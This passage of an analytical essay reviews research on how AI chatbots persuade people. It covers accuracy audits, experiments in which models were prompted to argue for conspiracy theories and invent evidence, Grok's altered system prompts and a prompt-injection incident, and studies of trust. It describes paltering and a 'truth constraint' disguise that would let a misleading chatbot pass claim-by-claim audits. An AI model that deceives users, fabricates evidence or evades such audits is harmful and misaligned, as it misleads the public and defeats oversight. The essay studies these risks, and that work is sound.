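The false claims look like a by-product of the push for persuasion. A model that has to keep producing claims may use the well-established ones first and then turn to more doubtful ones. Inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion in any of the experiments once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. When they told the largest Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but its accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, so this was a weak test of how well lies can persuade.

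Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes the more informative chatbots as prone to lying. But the grades measure inaccuracy, and a model can be inaccurate without trying to deceive, so these falsehoods are not direct evidence about P(tries).

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most effective combinations of model, training and prompt would shift opinions by 15.9 points. Those conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate across all conditions.

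Accuracy could still matter if listeners discounted false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that they do. Its experiments compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters, again on British policy questions. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was correlated just as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

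The same experiments provide the best evidence that the number of claims drives the effect. When the researchers limited the AI to a human debater's message length and writing speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It then did no better than coached elite debaters, whom it had beaten by about 4 points without these limits.

People cannot easily check policy statistics from memory, so they may be better at catching falsehoods on subjects they know well. Policy questions also rarely have a side that a fact-checker could call true, so neither set of experiments measures the truth advantage itself. They do show that accuracy can fall while persuasive power rises, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that persuasive power depends on truth. A direct test needs the same model to argue for and against a false claim. The 2026 experiments did this, and most models could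 raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

### High accuracy as evidence about training

A defender of the argument can use these results to support its conclusion. If pushing a model towards persuasion makes it less accurate, then a very accurate chatbot has probably not been pushed that way, and its record would be reassuring, though for a different reason.

How reassuring it is depends on how many extra errors the push would cause. By Bayes' rule,

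odds of a push after the audit = odds before × P(audit result | push) / P(audit result | no push)

Suppose that without a push the model would get one claim in a hundred wrong. It would then have a 28% chance of a clean 128-claim audit, as worked out earlier. If 30% of its claims were inaccurate, as with the most persuasive models in the *Science* study, it would have practically no chance of a clean audit. A clean audit therefore rules out a push that lowers accuracy that much.

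Reward modelling would be much harder to detect, because it lowered the Llama models' accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points. If it added the same 2.2 points to the accurate model's error rate, bringing it to 3.2%, the chance of a clean audit would drop to 1.6%. A clean audit would then cut the odds of a push by a factor of about 18. An observer who had thought a push 20% likely would lower that estimate to 1.4%.

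But the Llama models made far more errors to begin with. The smaller one got roughly 30% of its claims wrong, and 2.2 points is less than a tenth of that. If a push increases errors in proportion, the accurate model's error rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.1%. Its chance of a clean audit would still be 24%, and the observer's suspicion would fall from 20% to 18%. The experiments do not show which assumption is closer to the truth for a very accurate model, so the same audit could be strong evidence or almost none.

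The 2024 debunking chatbot also shows that an AI system can be both persuasive and accurate. It was accurate even though the researchers' system prompt pushed it towards persuasion, so accuracy doesn't rule out such a push. It probably had enough true material to argue from because the conspiracy theories were well known. On subjects like these, a developer might push a system quite hard towards persuasion before its accuracy suffered.

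A developer who knows that auditors count false claims could also train a model to be both persuasive and accurate. The inference from accuracy to safety is strongest when nobody has done this and auditors can compare the model with an earlier version on the same subjects. A drop in accuracy between versions would be a useful warning. A high accuracy score for a single version is weaker evidence, and it doesn't show how persuasive the model would be if someone told it to mislead.

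### Whether more power is harmless

The last step of the argument also depends on how people use the power. Suppose that a chatbot moves people *t* points when it argues for something true and *r* × *t* points when it argues for something false, and that a share *q* of its conversations are on the false side. Average movement towards the truth is then

*t* × [(1 − *q*) − *r* × *q*]

More persuasive power means a larger *t*, which magnifies the expression in brackets. If truth has no advantage (*r* = 1), more power makes beliefs more accurate on average as long as fewer than half of the conversations argue for falsehoods. If falsehood is half as persuasive as truth (*r* = 0.5), the limit rises to two-thirds. Unless *r* is zero, more power makes beliefs less accurate on average when a large enough share of conversations argue for falsehoods.

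An average can also hide serious harm. Someone who refuses a vaccine because of a false claim gains nothing when someone else stops believing that the moon landing was staged.

This persuasive power has limits. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months after the 2026 study's policy conversations, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Those conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people may spend that long arguing about policy with a chatbot unless they are paid to. These limits apply to true and false conclusions alike, so they reduce the AI's power to persuade without making it a safer kind of power.

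### Persuasion and manipulation

A chatbot can also influence people in ways they would object to, even when its conclusion is true. Persuading someone here means offering reasons and letting the person judge them. Manipulating someone means bypassing that judgement, for example by creating a false impression, playing on fear or hiding one's purpose. By these definitions, people can persuade others of something false or manipulate them into believing something true.

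Accurate persuasion can still be manipulative, because a speaker can mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering. Persuasion can also be inaccurate without being manipulative, as when a doctor sincerely passes on outdated advice.

In the COVID-19 experiment by Ballot and colleagues, listeners' false belief about who was speaking nearly doubled the chatbot's persuasive effect. The chatbot could exploit that belief while making only true claims about the virus. The researchers used the deception to study its effect, but a deployer could use it to gain influence. An audit of the chatbot's claims about COVID-19 would give the same score with or without the deception.

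It is less clear whether the sheer number of claims can be manipulative. Few people could check 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to evaluate its claims and argue back. However, opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, and the AI's effect did not fade faster than that of the human persuaders. After several months, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. This is some evidence that people had weighed what they read, though the human figure is too uncertain for a close comparison.

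One practical test is whether the influence survives when people know the persuader's aim, and the chatbots do well on it. The debunking in *Just the facts* still worked when participants knew that the AI aimed to change their minds, and according to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. But a chatbot can be open about its aim and still mislead people with true statements. A user who knows which side the chatbot is on can guess that it has left something out, but would have to look elsewhere to find out what.

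## What happens when the same model is told to mislead

A deployer can reverse what a chatbot argues for without retraining it, by changing the system prompt. Training makes the model good at following instructions, including those in the system prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of system prompts and users' attitudes to them, notes that these prompts take precedence over the user's own messages. If a deployer changes "persuade the user that this theory is false" to "persuade the user that this theory is true", the same model can produce equally fluent arguments for the other side.

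The user would see the same product name and screen as before. Most companies keep their system prompts confidential, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), and many models have instructions not to reveal them. An earlier accuracy audit would not show the change either, because it covered only the old configuration. A new test of the underlying model would also miss the change if testers used their own prompt instead of the deployer's. *Position is Power* (2025) therefore recommends that auditors examine system prompts as a separate layer, in addition to training data and outputs.

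In 2026, Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults to test whether models follow instructions to mislead people and whether people then believe the models.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued against the theory (debunking) or for it (bunking), and asked them to rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The 2024 experiment had admitted only people who leaned towards belief, and they had little room to move up the scale. People near the middle can move about as far in either direction, so the effects of debunking and bunking can be compared.

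The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, a research organisation, had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. The system prompt told the model to try to persuade and to stick to its assigned side, and explicitly allowed lies and invented evidence. Average belief among the 1,092 participants started at 55. It fell by 12.1 points after debunking and rose by 13.6 after bunking. The truth advantage was therefore −1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0 to 1.0.

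In the second experiment, 814 people talked to GPT-4o with OpenAI's normal safeguards, which made almost no difference. The model tried to persuade people in 97% of the bunking conversations, the same share as the version without safeguards. Belief rose by 11.9 points after bunking and fell by 12.9 after debunking. The shift towards false claims was about as large as the shift away from them, whereas it should have been close to zero if persuasive power depended on truth.

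In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7% after bunking, a difference that the averages don't show. Bunking tended to persuade many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to give it up. The truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

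Bunking could still produce extreme changes in individuals. One participant in the second experiment gave a 49% rating to the idea that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft, to control behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the theory and made up evidence for it, and the participant's rating rose to 99%.

These experiments had no control group, so the researchers relied on earlier studies in which people who chatted about something else hardly changed their beliefs. The experiments also don't show how long the effect of bunking lasts, because the team corrected the people it had misled straight after the conversation. Firm sceptics might also have been harder to move than people who were already unsure.

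### Trust and correction

Participants in the first experiment rated the bunking chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and its information as newer to them (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and by 0.37 after debunking. Ordinary GPT-4o received similar ratings in the second experiment, though the difference in trust was not quite statistically significant. One likely reason is that participants had chosen theories they found half-credible, so the bunking chatbot agreed with them, whereas the debunking chatbot contradicted them.

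A deployer who watched only user ratings would therefore see no warning after such a switch, and might see the ratings improve.

Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the model had obeyed, from all four experiments, and reported that people rated the debunking chatbot higher, by 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.09 on trust. This conflicts with the earlier ratings, unless the fourth experiment favoured debunking by more than a full standard deviation. A reversed sign seems likelier, especially since the first two experiments each found a trust difference of 0.09 in favour of bunking. In the pooled data, people who already trusted AI also changed their beliefs more readily in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

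The beliefs that bunking created were easy to correct. The researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, then had a model rebut the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. With ordinary GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below that initial level. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99% ended at 10%.

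However, the correcting model had the full transcript and the first chatbot's secret instructions, and the correction began within minutes. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to discover the change and then reach the people who had talked to the chatbot in the meantime.

### The truth constraint

The third experiment, with 818 people, added a truth constraint to the prompt for ordinary GPT-4o, which had previously been allowed to lie. The model now had to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", even if the conspiracy it was arguing for had not happened. Another AI model with web search graded the factual claims in all three experiments from 0 to 100. The table counts claims that scored below 40 as false.

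| Version of GPT-4o | Average accuracy score (bunking / debunking) | False claims (bunking / debunking) | Change in belief (bunking / debunking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 65.0 / 77.2 | 26.5% / 11.8% | +13.6 / −12.1 |
| Ordinary | 67.5 / 87.0 | 22.8% / 4.5% | +11.9 / −12.9 |
| Ordinary, with truth constraint | 85.6 / 89.9 | 5.9% / 4.0% | +4.6 / −11.0 |

GPT-4o could evidently identify doubtful claims fairly well, since it made far fewer false ones when the prompt asked for accuracy. That instruction cut the effect of bunking by almost two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. These figures come from the paper's July 2026 version. The January version gave accuracy scores of 90 and 91 and a rise in belief of 4.8 points. The July scores cover only concrete claims that bear on the theory, which may be why they are further apart.

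Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model did not do as it was told. In 14.8% of the bunking conversations it did not argue for the theory. Often it began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. The rise in the other conversations must then have been about

(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points

So even when the model obeyed, the constraint reduced the effect of bunking from about 12 points to about 8, and the conversations in which it disobeyed brought the average down to 4.6. On this estimate, disobedience accounts for a little less than half of the drop, though Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to it. This estimate is rough, because the theories that the model would not defend were probably harder to defend anyway.

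A truth constraint in the system prompt helps a deployer who wants an accurate chatbot, but it doesn't protect users from one who wants to mislead them, since that deployer can leave it out. The researchers describe it as a proof of concept, not a robust safeguard.

### Paltering and claim-by-claim audits

An accurate chatbot can still raise belief in a false theory by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. To argue that aircraft spray chemicals to control the population, it can say that the US Navy sprayed bacteria over San Francisco in 1950 to test the city's vulnerability to a biological attack, that American planes seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to cause rain, and that scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. These facts are not evidence about the white trails behind airliners, and the chatbot can leave out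 that those trails are mostly ice formed from water vapour in the engine exhaust.

GPT-4o seems to have done something similar. In the most accurate quarter of bunking conversations in each of Costello and colleagues' experiments, belief still rose by 10.7 points without safeguards, 11.5 with ordinary GPT-4o and 5.1 under the truth constraint. Each figure comes from only about a hundred people, and some theories have more true material in their favour. But bunking did not depend on many false claims.

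An audit that grades claims one at a time would have trouble detecting that a chatbot had been told to mislead. Under the truth constraint, 5.9% of the bunking chatbot's claims were false, compared with 4.5% for ordinary GPT-4o arguing against conspiracy theories. In a sample of 128 claims, the size of the 2024 audit, an auditor would expect seven or eight false claims from the misleading chatbot and about six from the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 4,000 claims from each chatbot, even if the claims were independent. The result would show only that one chatbot makes slightly more false claims.

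The same audit would easily catch ordinary GPT-4o with permission to lie, which made false claims 22.8% of the time when bunking, or about 29 in a sample of 128. A deployer who expected an audit could therefore add a truth constraint as a disguise. When the constrained chatbot obeyed the instruction to mislead, it kept 64% of ordinary GPT-4o's bunking effect. The deployer would lose about a third of the chatbot's power to mislead, plus the conversations in which the model argued the other way.

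Better fact-checking software would not solve this problem by itself. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that splitting a text into claims may lose what the text implies, even if it preserves what the text states. Checking the sources doesn't help much either. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies the ways language models deceive, includes citing real sources selectively and quoting them accurately but out of context. Both can pass a check that the source exists and contains the quoted words.

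*RCMN* (2026) tested how well models understand misleading public messages when given only the claim and some context. The models could often infer how readers would probably interpret a message and what its author intended. They were considerably less reliable at identifying how the message misled readers, particularly when it did so by omission.

The conspiracy experiments allowed a simpler check, because the chatbot's conclusion was itself a factual claim. An auditor who checked that conclusion would have found a false theory about nine times out of ten. This works less well when experts disagree about the conclusion, or when the chatbot leaves the user to draw it.

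### Models that refuse

The fourth experiment gave each of 1,272 people one of four leading models from early 2026. The models had their normal safeguards and a prompt that again allowed invented evidence. To measure obedience, Costello and colleagues used a test from *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), in which a second model judges whether a reply tries to persuade the user of the assigned position. In a validation exercise, its judgements agreed with human ones 84% of the time.

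| Model told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When told to argue for a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Its training kept P(tries) low even when the deployer wanted to deceive people, while the other three models offered almost no such protection. Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini but changed people's beliefs at least as much, which fits the earlier finding that inaccurate claims don't make a model more persuasive.

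This experiment also found a large truth advantage in what people said they would post online. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After bunking by Claude or Grok, the share who would post in support rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was quite significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. That could slow the spread of a false belief, but it wouldn't stop someone from acting on the belief without posting about it.

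GPT-5.2's refusals are evidence about only one version of one company's model. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that its predecessor GPT-5.1 refused only 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or the undermining of human control over AI. Claude Opus 4.5 refused about as often, but Claude Opus 4.6 complied 97% of the time in the experiment above. The prompts and theories differed, so the comparison is loose, but neither company's next version behaved much like the last. Compliance also rose and fell over a year of Google's Gemini Pro releases. On plainly harmful topics such as violence, Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade people about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one, so an audit at one setting would be a poor guide to behavior at the other.

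A company's written policy cannot replace such tests. The policies that *It's the Thought that Counts* examined all prohibited harmful persuasion and factual inaccuracy, but many of the companies' models engaged in harmful persuasion when simply asked.

A deployer can also choose a different model. In a five-week student project in 2026, Begmuratov repeated the persuasion test with four open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. The models argued for conspiracy theories in 85–100% of cases. GPT-5.2's refusals protect a product's users only while the deployer keeps using GPT-5.2.

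### Grok's changed instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers questions in public on Musk's social network X. Several times in 2025, people noticed changes to its instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes an early case from February, when users who asked to see Grok's reasoning found instructions to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI reversed the change, which one of its engineers blamed on an employee acting without approval.

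On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone altered Grok's prompt again. For several hours, Grok replied to unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim unsupported by evidence. People noticed the change because the replies were irrelevant to the questions. One question, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), came from a baseball podcast and was about a player's statistics.

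The next day xAI announced that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policy. xAI did not identify who was responsible, but Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person had got around the existing review process. The company promised stricter review and a team to monitor Grok around the clock. According to its statement in IT-Online, it also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.

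Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added instructions to the published prompt for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. Publication worked as intended at first, because people could read and criticise the new lines. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the complaints on the morning of 8 July. The same day, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler, and xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening.

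Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been too eager to please users. xAI later explained, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that an update to other code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had changed Grok's behaviour. The Decoder reports that the update accidentally added outdated instructions to the prompt. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI removed the old code and published a new prompt.

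Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, then checked the prompt history on GitHub and found that the lines xAI blamed had never appeared there. The company published its prompts by hand, and Willison urged it to automate this. Two days before xAI's explanation came out, he had guessed that the new lines in the published prompt were the cause. His guess was reasonable, but the published prompt was incomplete, so readers could see a plausible cause but not the instructions that xAI later blamed.

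Training may also be part of the explanation. Willison quotes Ian Bicking, who objects that a small change to the prompt cannot make other companies' models praise Nazism, and concludes that xAI's training must have left Grok unusually easy to steer. GPT-5.2's refusals support the general point that training can limit what a prompt can make a model do.

People noticed all these changes because Grok's replies were off-topic or shocking, or because Grok displayed the instruction. An instruction to mislead users with true statements, only when they raised a particular subject, would have produced polite and relevant answers. Participants in the conspiracy experiments did not find the chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories any more biased than the one that argued against them. So there may have been subtler changes, at xAI or elsewhere, that nobody noticed.

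### What published prompts can show

A published prompt lets outsiders see what a company tells its chatbot on subjects where the company has an interest. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. In August, Willison quoted the prompt for a later model, Claude Opus 5. In it, Anthropic told the model to confirm the suspension if asked, give a fair account without personal opinions, and point users to Anthropic's own statement. Readers can judge whether those instructions are reasonable. If the published text was complete, they could also have seen any instruction to deny the suspension.

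Few companies let outsiders read their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published their chatbots' prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not for their most advanced systems. Anthropic had also promised to log changes, and had updated each model's prompt between one and four times, few enough for an outsider to follow. In 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the prompts of its chat products, so xAI may have stopped publishing its prompts, or Willison may have stopped counting it.

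Anthropic's commitment does not cover other companies that build products on its models and write their own prompts, and those may be the companies users most need to check. Even a company that published its entire prompt might not disclose everything the model received, because the model's developer may have added instructions the company doesn't know about. In August 2025, Willison found signs that OpenAI was adding hidden instructions to GPT-5 when outside developers used it.

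Some behaviour doesn't come from the system prompt. The Decoder reports that when users asked Grok 4 about controversial subjects in July 2025, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering, although nothing in its official prompt told it to. Willison thought this most likely happened because the model could identify Musk as the owner of the company that made it. xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. In August 2026, users got Grok to post false accusations about Musk by putting them in their profiles and asking it to repeat the text, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*. A record of changes to the system prompt would have shown nothing unusual in either case.

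Readers also need to know which model receives the prompt, since Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories when told to mislead, while GPT-5.2 mostly debunked them despite the same instruction. They may not be able to identify the model from the product name. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Grok Bot will use other companies' models, including one of Anthropic's.

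*AISPA* (2026) proposes a compromise for companies that want to keep their prompts secret. An independent auditor would read the confidential prompt and publish whether it passed. Since a company can rewrite its prompt in minutes, the published result would need to identify the text it covered. The company could publish a digital fingerprint of the prompt, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. Users could then tell whether the prompt had changed since the audit, but not how, and they would still have to trust that the fingerprint came from the prompt in use.

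Someone has to run a new prompt to find out what it changes. Auditors could ask the live product the same questions before and after each prompt change, and check which conclusions it argues for and whether its claims are true. This would also detect changes in the model or in hidden instructions, as long as the deployer could not recognise the auditors and give them different answers.

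## Whether a good record makes people easier to mislead

The worry about earned trust rests on the claim that people believe a falsehood more readily if its source has been right before. If they do, a good record raises the chance that an attempt to deceive succeeds, which is one of the two probabilities that make up the risk. Decades of research on human sources support the claim in general. With chatbots, the effect seems to depend on whether people find out that the chatbot was right and how sure they were of their own answer.

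### Credible authors and reliable advisers

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students short articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students thought the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written the submarine article, while others thought it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Articles from sources that students generally trusted changed opinions in a net 23.0% of cases (changes towards the article's conclusion minus changes away from it), compared with 6.6% for distrusted sources. The students learned about the same number of facts from both, so credibility affected whether they accepted a conclusion, not how much they learned.

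Four weeks later, the students had also become less sceptical of what the distrusted sources had told them, apparently because they remembered the content but no longer connected it with its author. If the same happens with chatbots, exposing one as unreliable may only temporarily protect people who have already talked to it.

*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of later research and found that credible sources were generally more persuasive, although under certain conditions credibility made them less so.

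The students did not respect Oppenheimer because they had checked what he said. Experiments on advice come closer to testing the effect of a record, because people take advice from the same adviser several times. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion and judge an adviser's quality quickly. They also revise that judgement unevenly, so an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. However, advisers in these experiments usually only give a number or pick one of two options, whereas a chatbot can also explain its answer, reply to objections and flatter the person asking.

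### Four questions and then a fifth

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant a good or bad record of accuracy, then measured how well it could change people's minds. They report that no earlier study of persuasion by language models had systematically varied the model's accuracy.

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. In one question, a person in a canoe in a swimming pool drops a rock overboard, and participants had to say whether the pool's water level goes up or down. It goes down, because a rock in a boat displaces its own weight in water, while a sunken rock displaces only its own volume. The questions were hard enough that people got about half of them wrong.

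Each participant then discussed five of the questions with the assistant. The first four set up the assistant's record. The participant had answered all four with high confidence, two correctly and two wrongly. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer on all four, on two or on none. On the fifth question it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

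The assistant in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. It was prompted to persuade people of the assigned answer and was allowed to lie. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. This is feedback, meaning that people who have taken advice learn from an outside source whether it was right. The table gives the share of participants who adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

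| Experiment | Participant's view on the fifth question | Feedback | Assistant right on all four | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third (106 students) | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third (97 students) | Confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
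| Fourth (140 online participants) | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

In the third experiment, the assistant always argued for a false answer to the fifth question. In the other experiments, it argued for a false answer with about half of the participants and for the true answer with the rest.

### What people did when they saw the answers

In the first experiment, the fifth question was one the participant had been least sure about, with an average confidence of 21%. The assistant with a perfect record tried to talk 24 people out of a correct answer and succeeded with 23 (96%). The assistant that had been right half the time succeeded with 71% of the people it tried to mislead. These groups are small, so the true rate for the assistant with a perfect record could be as low as about 79%.

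People who are unsure of an answer might change it anyway. Jones and colleagues allowed for this with a simple formula. If *c* is a person's confidence in the original answer, from 0 to 1, the chance of a switch without any persuasion is

(1 − *c*) / 2

The rate of switching ranges from 0% for people who are certain to 50% for people who have no idea. The average for the fifth question was 40%. Participants had seen one assistant be wrong four times in a row and rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but even that assistant exceeded the average, at 61%. People can evidently distrust an adviser and still take its advice when they have little other information.

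The third experiment made the assistant's task harder by using as the fifth question the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. With feedback, the assistant with a perfect record talked 67% of people out of the correct answer, while the one that had always been wrong did so with 21%. Only about 3% would have switched without persuasion, according to the formula. This is the clearest evidence for the worry about earned trust, since the two assistants ran on the same model with the same permission to lie and differed only in their records.

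Some of the false answers were hard to defend, and the model occasionally gave up. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. It reaches half of its ten-day size on day nine, but the model sometimes had to argue for day five, and it abandoned that claim in 54% of those conversations. Giving up lowered the success rates for false answers, especially in the third experiment. GPT-5, the newer OpenAI model in the fourth experiment, never gave up in 702 conversations. The questions had changed by then, but Jones and colleagues think most of the remaining difference came from the model.

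Participants learned from feedback that the assistant was unreliable, but not why. In the first experiment, those who had talked to the assistant that was always wrong thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers (5.9), though only the second was true. A user who catches a deceptive chatbot in a falsehood may therefore think it made an honest mistake.

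### What people did when they did not

Without feedback, the record made no reliable difference. In the second experiment, all three assistants persuaded about nine people in ten. In the third, the assistant that had always been wrong did slightly better than the one that had always been right (48% against 38%), but that could easily be due to chance.

The second experiment took place at a different time from the first, so its students might have differed from those in the first. The third experiment assigned people at random to feedback or no feedback, which removed that doubt, and the pattern was the same.

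Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. In the second experiment, people said that the assistant with the perfect record had been wrong less often than the others. Yet this had no effect on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

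In older experiments on advice, people could sometimes judge an adviser without feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to guess the years of historical events. Even someone who doesn't know the exact year of the US constitution can tell that an adviser who dates it to 1450 lacks knowledge. An answer of "up" or "down" reveals much less, and a language model can supply a plausible explanation for either.

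Prompt and clear feedback is probably rare in ordinary use, because people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know. They may wait years to learn whether financial advice was good, and they may never learn whether a chatbot was right about a quarrel with a friend. The debunking conversations also lacked such feedback, since people who argue with a chatbot about the Kennedy assassination don't then find out for certain who was right. That may be why trust in AI could rise even after conversations in which Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue for conspiracy theories.

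An excellent record gives a chatbot no extra power to mislead users who never learn about it. The record may reassure auditors without making those users more trusting. But a chatbot with a terrible record would also keep its influence over users who didn't know about it.

A published audit might have the same effect as feedback. If people read that fact-checkers rated 99% of a chatbot's claims true, they may trust it much as the students did after seeing four correct answers. Jones and colleagues didn't test this, but they cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on computer systems that the researchers had described as accurate. Those systems made simple predictions and didn't hold conversations.

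### Human advisers with the same record

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, whom the researchers recruited online and gave the same task. Everyone who received advice got feedback. They did not know whether the adviser was a person or a machine, though 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly that it was an AI. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as a typical human adviser's.

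Across all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. GPT-5 also gained far more from a good record. On the fifth question, it persuaded 90% of people after being right four times and 55% after being right twice. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance.

This is hard to explain if people learn only how often a source is right, because the human and AI advisers had been right equally often. People may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, which would make its record seem a better guide to its future answers. The human advisers may also have gained less trust from their good record because they explained correct answers badly, and a listener who notices that a correct answer came with a nonsensical explanation has little reason to trust the next explanation.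 One adviser told a participant that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". When human advisers argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, while GPT-5 did so in fewer than 5%.

If ordinary people gained less from a good record than GPT-5 did because their explanations were poor, human experts might gain as much as GPT-5. The experiment compared a capable model with people who often didn't know the subject, so it cannot show that people give machines more credit than humans for being right.

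The third experiment suggests that the credit a source earns by being right does not depend much on conversation. Half of the participants had no conversation and saw only a line stating which answer was correct. When these participants received feedback, 25% adopted a false answer if the source had been right four times, compared with 6% if it had been wrong four times. Conversations were more persuasive than bare statements, but the planned analysis found no sign that a good record helped them more. Participants seem to have learned that a source was usually right without forming a bond with it.

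### Trust that starts high

In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before GPT-5 had any record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, but the increase was not statistically significant. In the group where it had been right only twice, the figure fell to 55%. These results don't quite fit a simple version of the worry, in which people start out cautious and become more trusting with each accurate answer. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in language models through errors more than they gain it through accuracy.

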